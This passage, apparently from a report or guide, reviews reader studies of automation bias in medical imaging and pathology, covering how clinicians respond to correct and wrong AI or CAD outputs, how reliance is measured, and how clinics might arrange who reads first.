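An early experiment of this kind tested computer-aided detection, the older software that marks mammograms. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer, together with the software's output. They chose the cases so that the output was wrong for half of the cancers. To understand their surprising results, they asked 19 other readers to interpret the same mammograms without the software.

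Readers with the software had significantly lower average sensitivity than readers without it. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly, as would be expected if readers took a missing mark as reassurance. The overall decline does not show that the product lowered sensitivity in clinics, because the researchers had made it fail far more often than usual. In the break-even example, a model that marked only half of the cancers would also have made the radiologist worse. The two groups were made up of different people, and the unmarked cancers may have been harder to detect, so a difference in skill could have contributed to the gap.

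Later laboratory experiments found the same pattern. *The message matters*, a paper on how such software words its recommendations, summarises their results. A correct prompt reduced misses, but when the software failed to highlight the cancer or highlighted another area, people missed more cancers than they did with no software.

### Wrong suggestions from a simulated model

In the best-known recent experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with a fake AI system that they presented as real. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images and deciding what should happen next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

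| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study. Dratsch said he was surprised that even this group was affected.

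Differences this large are hard to attribute to chance, and they show that the suggestions strongly influenced the radiologists. But they don't measure how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because the two columns compare different mammograms, all read with a suggestion. An unaided radiologist might not have rated 80% correctly. If she would have rated 65% correctly, then correct suggestions raised her accuracy by 15 points and wrong ones lowered it by 45, so a quarter of the 60-point gap was a benefit. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder than the others, those suggestions did even less harm.

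The same gap in the design makes the differences between the groups harder to interpret. The very experienced radiologists may have been better at resisting wrong suggestions, or just better at rating those 12 mammograms. All three groups scored about 80% with correct suggestions, but correct suggestions can hide differences in skill. The very experienced group also had only five members.

It is also unclear whether the radiologists deferred to the system because it was automated. Roy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The wrong advice lowered accuracy under both labels. The radiologists may therefore have anchored on the suggested category regardless of its source. If so, warning them about computers would do little good.

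Simulation let the researchers choose how often the system was wrong and on which mammograms. Real models tend to fail on cases that people also find hard. Readers would get more of the ordinary cases right on their own, so errors planted on those cases can turn more correct answers into wrong ones, and they probably exaggerate the harm of an average error in a clinic. Planted errors are still a fair test of failures unrelated to difficulty, such as a software fault or a mix-up between patients.

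The results also depend on the 30% error rate. If the inexperienced radiologists always responded as they did here, their overall accuracy would be 61.7% with a system that is wrong 30% of the time and 78.5% with one that is wrong 2% of the time. If they had scored 70% unaided (an invented figure), the system would have helped them if it was wrong on fewer than 16% of mammograms. But they would probably respond differently at a different error rate. Some may have noticed the errors and grown wary, in which case a more accurate model would be more likely to mislead them when it was wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start had the opposite effect, encouraging trust. The experiment can't show which effect was stronger, so its percentages are a poor guide to how radiologists would perform with any particular product.

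The review *Augmentation or erosion?* judges the field similarly. It assigns the grade "signal" to the evidence that relying on AI harms clinicians. It reserves this grade for single studies and for designs with a serious weakness, such as a missing comparison group.

### False marks from a real product

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) avoided several of these problems in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* by using real errors from a commercial product. The product marks suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery that may burst) on scans of the brain's blood vessels. The researchers chose ten scans on which it had marked at least one harmless structure, such as a loop in a vessel, and ten on which all its marks were correct. Two senior neuroradiologists, working independently, agreed on the right answer for every scan.

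Nine radiologists read all 20 scans with and without the marks, at least four weeks apart. In each session they had the marks for only half of the scans, so practice could not favour either condition. They did not know the study's design. As in the mammography experiment, they first saw a few correct examples, and the researchers told them to look at the marks before the original images.

The researchers then compared how each radiologist rated the falsely marked places with and without the mark. Each group consisted of three people, who together made 30 such ratings:

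| Radiologists | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" without the mark | With the false mark | Recommended an MRI follow-up without the mark | With the false mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

Only the changes in the inexperienced group were statistically significant. Even without the marks, the inexperienced radiologists had some doubt about 11 of the 30 places, because the software's false marks fell on vessels that also look odd to people. A study with only aided readings would have reported doubts about 23 of the 30 places and attributed all of them to the software.

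The marks also helped the same inexperienced radiologists. Their sensitivity for aneurysms rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a decline that could be due to chance. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common aneurysms are. Kim and colleagues put the prevalence at about 2%, so for every patient who could gain from the higher sensitivity, about 49 would be exposed to false marks.

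The study was small, with three radiologists in each group and ten falsely marked scans, so one unusual person or scan could change the results considerably. The researchers also chose scans based on what the software had marked, so they did not test what happens when it misses an aneurysm. Misses may well be the greater danger, because many of the radiologists worried little about them, assuming that the makers had tuned the product for high sensitivity.

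### Agreement and switching

Researchers measure reliance on wrong outputs in two main ways, and the results can differ widely. Agreement is the share of wrong outputs that the reader's final answer repeats. The switch rate counts only cases that the reader would have got right alone, and is the share of those in which a wrong output goes with a wrong final answer. Roy and colleagues write it as a conditional probability:

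switch rate = P(final answer wrong | first answer right and output wrong)

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, provide enough detail to work out both. They asked eight pathologists to diagnose 658 cases from digital slides of tissue, with and without a model's predicted diagnosis. The two readings were at least four weeks apart, and half of the pathologists, chosen at random, saw the predictions in the first session. The predictions raised their accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%. The gain was similar when the researchers used only the first session, so memory of the cases doesn't explain it.

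Each of the 5,264 aided readings has an unaided counterpart by the same pathologist. Raees and Papangelis point out that the first answer, the output and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The counts below follow from the figures that Guo and colleagues published:

| Unaided answer | Model's prediction | Aided answer | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 4,327 |
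| Right | Right | Wrong | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 22 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 473 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 324 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |

The model's prediction was wrong in 120 readings, and the pathologist's aided answer matched it in 93 of them. But the unaided answer had been right in only 12 of those 93. Four percentages describe these results:

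| Result | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12 of 5,264 | In what share of all readings did a correct diagnosis become wrong alongside a wrong prediction? |
| 10% | 12 of 120 | When the model was wrong, how often did this happen? |
| 35% | 12 of 34 | When the model was wrong and the pathologist was right alone, how often did this happen? |
| 78% | 93 of 120 | When the model was wrong, how often did the final diagnosis repeat its error, for whatever reason? |

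The 78% matters to a hospital that counts on pathologists to catch the model's errors, because it means that most of the errors went uncorrected. Guo and colleagues say the pathologists "adopted" the wrong predictions, but this word suggests more influence than the data can support, because the model failed on cases that the pathologists found very hard. Without the model, they had been right in only 34 of the 120 readings (28%), far below their usual 83%.

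Three of the four tasks also offered only two possible answers, such as benign or malignant, so any wrong answer matched a wrong prediction. In those tasks, the pathologists' answers matched the model's wrong prediction in 39 of 64 readings (61%) when they couldn't see it and in 45 of 64 (70%) when they could. Seeing the prediction therefore raised agreement by about 9 percentage points. An agreement rate alone means little because it includes answers that would have matched the prediction anyway.

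The 35% comes closest to measuring the pathologists' susceptibility, but it is imprecise. Even if the 34 readings were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 52%. They were not independent, because the full set of 120 readings came from eight pathologists reading the same 15 cases. Seven of those cases came from one task, working out where a tumour that had spread to the lung began.

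The model may not have caused all 12 changes, because people sometimes give different answers when they read the same slide twice. In 20 readings the aided diagnosis was wrong although the unaided one and the prediction were both right, and in four readings the aided diagnosis was right although the other two were wrong. Half of the pathologists did the aided reading first, so a "switch" in this trial is a difference between two sessions, not necessarily a change of mind. Asking some pathologists to read the cases twice without the model would show how often answers change without its influence.

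The 0.2% is useful for estimating the total harm in this trial, but it depends on the model and the cases as much as on the pathologists. It is the product of three shares:

0.2% = 2.3% (model wrong) × 28% (pathologist right alone) × 35% (correct answer lost)

Suppose the same pathologists used a model that was wrong in 10% of cases, and they could have diagnosed 80% of those cases correctly without it. If their switch rate stayed at 35%, they would lose a correct diagnosis in 2.8% of readings, about 12 times as many as before. Something like this might happen if a laboratory changed its scanner and the model began to fail on easy slides.

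The table also shows a larger loss that none of the four percentages includes. In 797 readings, the model was right and the pathologist was wrong without the model. The aided diagnosis was still wrong in 324 of these, so the pathologists failed to benefit from 41% of the correct predictions that could have helped them. In this trial, automation neglect left many more diagnoses wrong than wrong predictions caused. Experimenters who report only the results for wrong predictions would miss this, and might advise pathologists to be more sceptical when that would make their diagnoses worse overall.

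Guo and colleagues devised their classification of reliance after the trial. They published all the counts, so readers can recalculate the results, but a less open team could have reported only the 0.2%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, reports automation bias "in its purest form" at a rate of about 7%. Pathologists in the experiment were also reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were correct. The 7% is comparable with the 35% or 78% only if the researchers used the same kind of readings as the denominator.

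### How the reference standard changes the result

All of these measures require someone to know when the model is wrong. Baltay and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring the same answers twice. The 51 students who completed the study judged 50 knee X-rays with and without a model trained on labels from a public image collection. The researchers first scored the students against those labels. They then asked one radiologist and two trainee radiologists to grade the images independently, and this panel found 23 of the 50 too uncertain to classify.

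| | Scored by the collection's labels (50 images) | Scored by the panel (27 clear images) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the model | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy with the model | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Answers that repeated a model error, as a share of all aided answers | 15.6% | 7.8% |

The improvement was statistically significant when students were scored against the collection's labels, but not in the main analysis when they were scored against the panel's grades. Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 uncertain images, where the model moved students towards the answer that the collection happened to give, so scoring by the collection's labels counted this shift as better diagnosis.

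The rate of repeated errors halved for two reasons. Leaving out the uncertain images lowered it from 15.6% to 11.4%, and the panel's different answers on the remaining images lowered it further to 7.8%. The type of error also depended on how the uncertain knees were scored. When they counted as healthy, 247 of the 354 repeated errors were false alarms, but when they counted as arthritic, all 533 repeated errors were missed disease.

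These percentages are also shares of all aided answers. The model was wrong on 15 of the 50 images according to the collection's labels, so students agreed with 52% of its errors, about the rate expected from a coin toss. They agreed with 35% of the errors identified by the panel's grades.

The panel was not necessarily right. Its members agreed with one another only slightly better than chance on the full grading scale, and they tended to see more disease than the people who labelled the collection. The participants were teenagers without medical training, so the percentages don't apply to radiologists. But the problem would affect a study of radiologists just as much if the condition had no clear boundary and the model had learned from the labels used for scoring. It is less likely to arise with cancer confirmed by biopsy than with early arthritis on an X-ray.

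### Judging a study of reliance

Someone who has to decide whether a study's results apply to their own clinic can use the following rules.

- Ask for the counts of all eight combinations of unaided answer, output and final answer. Every measure above except agreement on tasks with more than two answers follows from them. If the researchers recorded no unaided answers, treat the agreement rate as an upper limit on the harm.
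- Count the distinct cases on which the model was wrong. There were 15 in the lung trial, 12 in the mammography experiment and 10 in the aneurysm study. With 15 cases, a single one can move the agreement rate by almost seven percentage points.
- Check which errors the readers faced. Resistance to false marks is no evidence that readers will notice an unmarked tumour.
- Look at how well readers did alone on the cases that the model got wrong. If they did as well as usual, the study tests how they would cope with unexpected failures. If they did much worse, as in the lung trial, it tests the errors that the model ordinarily makes, and it may contain too few correct answers to measure switching.
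- Replace the study's error rate with the clinic's own before estimating harm, and try a higher switch rate as well, because readers may become more trusting of a model that is rarely wrong.
- Compare the order of work and the display with the clinic's. A sequential study can't support a product that shows its marks from the start.
- Find out who supplied the reference standard, whether the model learned from the same labels, and what the researchers did with uncertain cases.
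- Weigh the correct outputs that readers rejected against the wrong ones that they accepted. A training course or a new display that reduces only one of the two may still leave patients worse off.

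## Finding out why readers follow or ignore the output

If a reader study shows that radiologists miss more tumours when the model leaves them unmarked, the clinic needs to find out why before it can decide what to change. A radiologist who stopped searching before she reached the tumour needs a way of working that makes her finish the search. If she looked at the tumour but judged it harmless because the model hadn't marked it, more searching won't help, but recording her own opinion before seeing the output might. If two readers in ten copy every output and the other eight ignore it, the clinic should start with those two. Readers may also misjudge how much the output adds to what they have already seen, as Agarwal and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

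### Attention

Eye trackers record where a reader looks and for how long. Researchers call a missed tumour a search error if the reader never looked at it, a recognition error if she looked at it only briefly, and a decision error if she looked at it for longer but dismissed it. A search error suggests a problem with attention and a decision error suggests a problem with judgement, while a recognition error could involve either.

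At the University of Nottingham, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases without software and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial product. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong:

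| Software's error | Cases | Measure | Median without software | Median with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 14 | Sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| False mark | 14 | Specificity | 21% | 39% |

The 71% and 39% in the first row are the figures in the earlier break-even example. They mean that a typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers without the software and five or six with it.

The second row shows the opposite of a commission error. A typical reader wrongly recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women without the software, but only eight or nine when it put false marks on their mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, with two marks scored 35 out of 100 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the software, and two did with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them.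 A reader already worried about a region may take a false mark with a score of 35 as evidence against cancer and dismiss the region.

The changes in gaze were much smaller. On cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with it and 0.47 without. Over 25 seconds, the median time for a case with no marks, the difference is less than one fixation. On healthy cases with false marks, fixations shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less when the software missed a cancer and looked more superficially at false marks. The researchers also stress that gaze changed only when the software was wrong. But the number of fixations per second doesn't show whether readers failed to look at the lost cancers or looked at them and dismissed them.

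A general reluctance to recall women in the second session would also lower sensitivity and raise specificity, without any lapse of attention. All ten readers worked without the software first, so the study can't separate the software's effect from the session's. Memory and practice would probably have helped them find the cancers again, so it is hard to attribute the whole 32-point fall to the order. Boredom or a stricter standard for recall could still explain part of it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a similar pattern in another set of cases with a high share of cancers. With AI support, sensitivity fell by 7%, specificity rose by 28%, and the average time for two readers to assess an examination fell from 21 to 13 seconds.

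Taib and colleagues' cases also differ from those seen in a clinic. The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, and 40 of the 60 women had cancer. As in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, so many errors may have made readers warier than they would be at work.

The researchers advise vendors to choose thresholds that reduce missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. They also advise against increasing the number of marks, because cases with four or more took 34 seconds to read instead of 25. Lowering the threshold adds marks, so a vendor could follow both recommendations only by building a better model. Readers also often failed to dismiss false marks, recalling about 60% of the healthy women who had them.

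Radiologists can look at less of an image and still read it more accurately. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 2025). The area under the curve rose from 0.93 without the software to 0.97 with it. The share of the breast close to a fixation fell from 11.1% to 9.5%, while the time spent looking at the tumour rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Total reading time barely changed, so the radiologists had moved some of their attention from the rest of the breast to the tumour. This is efficient when the software marks the tumour, but radiologists risk missing a tumour it hasn't marked, and an average over all 150 cases can't show how large that risk is.

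The radiologists did not reach the tumours any sooner with the software. Hall's *Mammography Study* (2025) reports the researchers' explanation that the marks appeared only after a click and the radiologists may have begun with their usual search. They did see an overall risk category before clicking. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that low scores reassured radiologists and helped them move quickly through normal cases, while high scores prompted a second look. This reassurance could lead to an omission error when a woman with cancer gets a low score.

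*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) tracked the gaze of three radiologists as they read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes marking suspected abnormalities. Of these X-rays, 120 contained a nodule or mass. The researchers placed the boxes themselves to imitate software with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. On the 96 X-rays with a correct box, the radiologists looked at the nodule or mass 1.3 seconds sooner than without boxes, and for 1.3 seconds longer. The readings also took 4.9 seconds longer, and the share of the lungs they examined rose by 10.5 percentage points. The researchers did not run this analysis on X-rays with missing or false boxes.

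All three radiologists read with the boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, and they covered more of the image with the boxes. In the Nottingham study, the unaided session came first, and readers made more fixations without the software. In both studies, readers may simply have looked harder the first time. Researchers who want to learn how marks affect attention need to randomise the order and report gaze separately for the tumours that the software missed.

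### Anchoring and time pressure

Researchers can measure how much a model influences a reader's judgement by asking for an estimate with and without the model's estimate on the screen. *Stuck on Suggestions* did this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. The experts judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with a model's estimate. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round.

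An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour cells. The study's 7% refers to the 38 of 560 aided estimates in which readers replaced a correct unaided estimate with a wrong one when the model was also wrong. This is a percentage of all aided estimates, so the comparable figure from the lung trial is 0.2%, not 35% or 78%. The rate is higher here, probably in part because the model made substantial errors on about half of the images.

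In 29 other estimates, the experts moved from a wrong answer to a correct one along with the model. They lost slightly more correct answers than they gained, although the difference could be due to chance. Yet their estimates moved closer to the truth on average, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points away without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both can be true because a small change near 25% can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, while a large improvement far from 25% does not change the count.

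The researchers also estimated how much weight the experts gave to each number:

aided estimate = constant + 0.55 × unaided estimate + 0.44 × model's estimate

They interpret the 0.44 as moderate anchoring, but giving weight to advice can be sensible, and averaging two estimates is the best policy if they are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. The experts also gave the model less weight when its estimate was worse than their own, though they did not ignore it. When Tversky and Kahneman introduced the idea of anchoring in 1974, they showed that even an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates. To separate anchoring from sensible use of advice, an experimenter could show some pathologists a number they know is unrelated to the image.

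With the countdown, the experts gave more weight to the model's estimate (0.48, up from 0.41) and less to their own (0.50, down from 0.57). The number of correct answers overturned by wrong advice was 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown. But in those cases, the final answers were further from the truth with the countdown, off by an average of 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4.

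The countdown can make an error larger without increasing the number of errors. Suppose the true value is 15%, an expert working alone would answer 20%, and the model estimates 40%. Leaving out the constant, she would answer about 28% without the countdown and 29% with it. Both answers are on the wrong side of 25%, so the extra weight she gives the model's estimate with the countdown only makes her existing error larger. It would create a new error only if the model's estimate were between about 31% and 33%.

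The extra weight probably explains only part of the growth, however. It shifts the answer by 7% of the gap between the two estimates, so even a gap of 50 points would make the answer only 3.5 points worse, less than half of the observed 8.4. The averages come from 19 widely varying answers in each condition, so chance could account for much of the difference. The experts were also less accurate alone when they had to hurry, so they had good reason to rely more on the model. A countdown on each image may also not have the same effect as a long queue of specimens, the usual source of time pressure in a laboratory.

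### Differences between readers

Averages can conceal readers who respond to the same output in opposite ways. The three radiologists in the chest X-ray study are an example. Each cell gives the number of correct answers without the boxes and then with them:

| X-rays | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with a nodule but no box | 7 → 8 | 8 → 2 | 5 → 7 |
| 12 healthy ones with a false box | 12 → 11 | 7 → 2 | 12 → 10 |
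| All 180 | 138 → 143 | 133 → 146 | 130 → 147 |

In the first row, the three radiologists together found 20 nodules without boxes and 17 with them. This modest decline came entirely from Radiologist 2, whose answers matched the boxes on 95% of all X-rays. On X-rays with a correct box, Radiologist 2 typically took about 5 seconds, compared with 13 to 15 for the other two.

Copying the boxes nevertheless improved Radiologist 2's results overall. This reader's unaided specificity was only 63%, well below that of the simulated software. Advice to be more sceptical might have prevented some of the new errors but lost a larger number of correct answers. A clinic that finds such a reader should first ask why the unaided readings are so poor.

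An older study suggests that computer aids may harm the best readers' performance most. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed an experiment in which 50 professionals had read 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, with and without an early computer aid that marked the images. The original researchers had found no significant average effect. Povyakalo and colleagues rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it unaided, and each reader's skill by unaided sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The skill score is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right.

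The software raised the 44 lower-rated readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six highest-rated readers' sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points, or about two cancers per reader. It had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the harder ones. The highest-rated readers therefore did worse mainly on cancers the software had missed, which suggests omission errors.

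Luck could produce the same pattern, because readers chosen for an unusually good result tend to do less well next time (regression to the mean). The six readers had found 40% of the harder cancers unaided, compared with 29% for the others. A fall of 14.5 points took them to about 26%, close to the others' unaided level. Povyakalo and colleagues thought regression to the mean was unlikely to matter much, because readers' ratings did not correlate significantly with their sensitivity. But they chose the boundaries between the groups after seeing the data, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis.

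A 2024 analysis of 140 radiologists from Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment shows why radiologists' unaided error and their benefit from the model should be measured on different cases. When the analysts used the same cases for both, weaker radiologists appeared to benefit more. Each extra point of unaided error was associated with roughly a third of a point of improvement. When the analysts used different cases for each, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

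Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict who would benefit either. The model's effect on individual radiologists ranged from a 1.3-point increase in error to a 1.4-point decrease on a 100-point scale. The model's accuracy mattered much more. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference standard, the radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 17 points. The model and the older mammography software are both out of date, but a clinic still can't tell from radiologists' backgrounds who will benefit, and has to compare each reader's results with and without the model.

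This seems to conflict with experiments in which experience protected readers from wrong outputs. Wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less in Dratsch and colleagues' study, and false marks did not sway the most experienced readers in Kim and colleagues' study. But those findings concern wrong outputs, while the benefit in the 140-radiologist analysis is the gains from good outputs minus the losses from bad ones. Suppose a junior reader gains 40 correct answers per 1,000 cases from a model's good outputs and loses 30 to its bad ones, while a senior reader gains 20 and loses 10. Both end up with ten more correct answers, even though the senior reader is much harder to mislead.

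The tumour cell experiment supports this explanation. Reliance, scored from 0 (ignoring the model) to 1 (adopting its answer), fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. The score covers both good and bad advice, so experts who rely less on the model avoid some of its errors but also miss some of its help. Experts who were more confident when working alone relied on the model slightly less. Those who were more confident in their aided answers relied on it more, so confidence in an aided answer is not evidence that the expert checked the model's advice.

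Less experienced readers, however, can lose more from wrong output without gaining more from correct output. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, correct feedback raised students' accuracy by 13.0 percentage points, close to the 13.4 for all participants. Wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points, twice the drop for the whole group. Such students would benefit more from learning to recognise wrong output than from a general warning against the software.

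### Rare disease and the decision to stop looking

Most of these experiments contained far more disease than a screening clinic sees, and people search differently when the target is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this in an American hospital. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, half with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists, so slowly that about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw contained cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, in which half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers the group had missed in everyday work.

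The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the second, the radiologists knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. Laboratory experiments that changed only the prevalence found the same pattern. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained a target, 16% when one in 10 did and 30% when one in 100 did.

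*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, describes a leading explanation. A searcher needs a certain amount of evidence before she calls something a target, and she gives up if she hasn't found one after a certain time. When targets are rare, she demands more evidence and gives up sooner. She misses more targets but usually raises fewer false alarms, because her standard for calling something a target has changed more than her ability to tell targets from other things. Evans and colleagues' radiologists also recalled fewer healthy women in everyday work than in the test session (20% compared with 27%), though the difference was not statistically significant.

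Feedback affects how strongly people respond to a target's rarity. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they learned whether their answers were right. Screening radiologists may never hear about the cancers they miss, but they soon find out that most of the women they recalled were healthy. This could make them increasingly reluctant to recall women, even if the model and its threshold stay the same.

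Cancer is even rarer among the images that a model leaves unmarked, which the radiologist has to search without its help. If seven in 1,000 women have cancer and the model has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82%, only about one in 780 women with unmarked images has cancer. In Nottingham, by contrast, 14 of the 20 unmarked mammograms contained cancer, assuming the software put no marks at all on the cancers it missed. Readers there had much more reason to keep searching than a radiologist in a clinic, and would probably have missed more of these cancers in everyday work, with or without the software. Whether the gap between 71% and 39% would also widen is unknown, because rarity makes unaided readers stop early too.

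Marks can add to the problem. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* warns designers of medical software about conspicuous marks, and cites earlier experiments in which over-reliance was strongest when the marks were visible from the start. Reminding readers to stay alert is unlikely to be enough. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have found the effect of rarity "particularly stubborn and difficult to mitigate".

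### From the pattern to the cause

Several causes can produce the same change in accuracy, so the table lists each likely cause with a check that could rule it out.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Readers miss unmarked tumours that their eyes never reached | They end the search too early | Randomise the order of sessions and compare gaze on the same tumours without the model |
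| Readers look at an unmarked tumour for some time and dismiss it | The model's silence or low score outweighs what they see | Ask for a probability before and after they see the output |
| Readers recall fewer women, both with and without cancer, whatever the model shows | They have adopted a stricter standard for recall, because disease is rare or because it is their second session | Have some readers do both sessions without the model, and vary the prevalence |
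| Estimates move towards the model's number by the same amount whether it is good or bad | Anchoring | Show some readers a number that they know to be irrelevant |
| Readers rely more on the model when hurried | They have less time to form their own view | Measure how much haste lowers their unaided accuracy, since relying more on the model may be sensible |
| Middling probabilities from the model make readers less accurate | They count evidence twice that they and the model both took from the image | Compare their changes of mind with those of a Bayesian reader |
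| The average stays the same, but some readers improve and others get worse | Readers differ in how they use the output, or the pattern is regression to the mean | Group readers by their results on one set of cases and test them on another |
| One reader agrees with almost every output | Copying | Compare the reader's unaided accuracy with the model's before discouraging it |

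## Deciding who reads first and which cases the model handles

A clinic can address several of these causes by changing whether and when the radiologist sees the model's output. The arrangements in use differ in which of the model's errors a person can still catch.

| Arrangement | Steps | A cancer the model misses | Healthy tissue it marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | She records an answer, then sees the output and may revise | She can find it in her own search, but may drop a doubtful finding when she sees no mark | She can dismiss the mark |
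| Shown at the same time | The image opens with the marks on it | She finds it only if she searches beyond the marks | She can dismiss the mark, but sees it before forming a view |
| Shown on request | She reads the image and opens the output if she wants it | She can find it as she would alone | She meets the mark only if she asks |
| First reader | The model marks the image, and she confirms, deletes or adds marks | She can add it, but starts from what looks like a finished reading | She can delete the mark |
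| Triage | The model's score decides how soon, or how many, people read the image | Someone still reads the image, but later or without a colleague | The image gets earlier or extra attention, and a reader can dismiss the mark |
| Sole reader of some cases | The model decides some cases and people read the rest | Nobody sees it if the model has cleared the image | A reader can dismiss the mark if the model passes the image on |

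Many European screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and further readers, called arbitrators, settle disagreements. In these programmes, the model can replace the second radiologist. The remaining radiologist never sees the model's output, so a lack of marks can't reassure her, and the arbitrators can dismiss its false marks.

Triage can change how many people read a scan or only the order in which scans are read. In the Swedish MASAI trial, only mammograms that the model scored 10 out of 10 got a second reading, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Hospitals also use triage to bring urgent scans forward. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a hospital where this cut the average wait for a report on scans showing a lung clot from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. It also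 cites a simulation in which the longest waits could grow. A patient whose clot the model misses may be among those who wait longer.

### Answering before seeing the output

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether readers use a model differently if they have to answer before seeing its output. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the model's output together with the image. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then saw the output and could revise. The model gave a confidence score for each finding and showed a red flag if the score was 60% or higher.

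The group that answered first agreed with the model less often, whether it was right or wrong. The figures below cover findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, where the reference standard is most reliable:

| | Output shown with the image | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 96% | 94% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 38% | 34% |

On these figures, answering before seeing the model's output lowers readers' accuracy by two percentage points when the model is right and raises it by four when the model is wrong. The two effects cancel out if the model is right two-thirds of the time. This model was right on 94% of all findings, so answering first would lower overall accuracy by about 1.6 points. The break-even point is rough because the differences are small and partly due to chance. The calculation also weights all errors equally. When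 the model was right, readers who saw its output from the start made fewer false alarms but missed slightly more of the findings that were present (11%, compared with 8% for those who answered first). If missed findings matter most, answering first could be the better choice.

Readers who answered before seeing the model's output rarely changed their answers, revising only 70 of 10,560, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the model. Both groups took roughly 190 seconds per image on average. Those who answered first found the model useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. A clinic that has its readers answer first may therefore pay for a model they mostly ignore.

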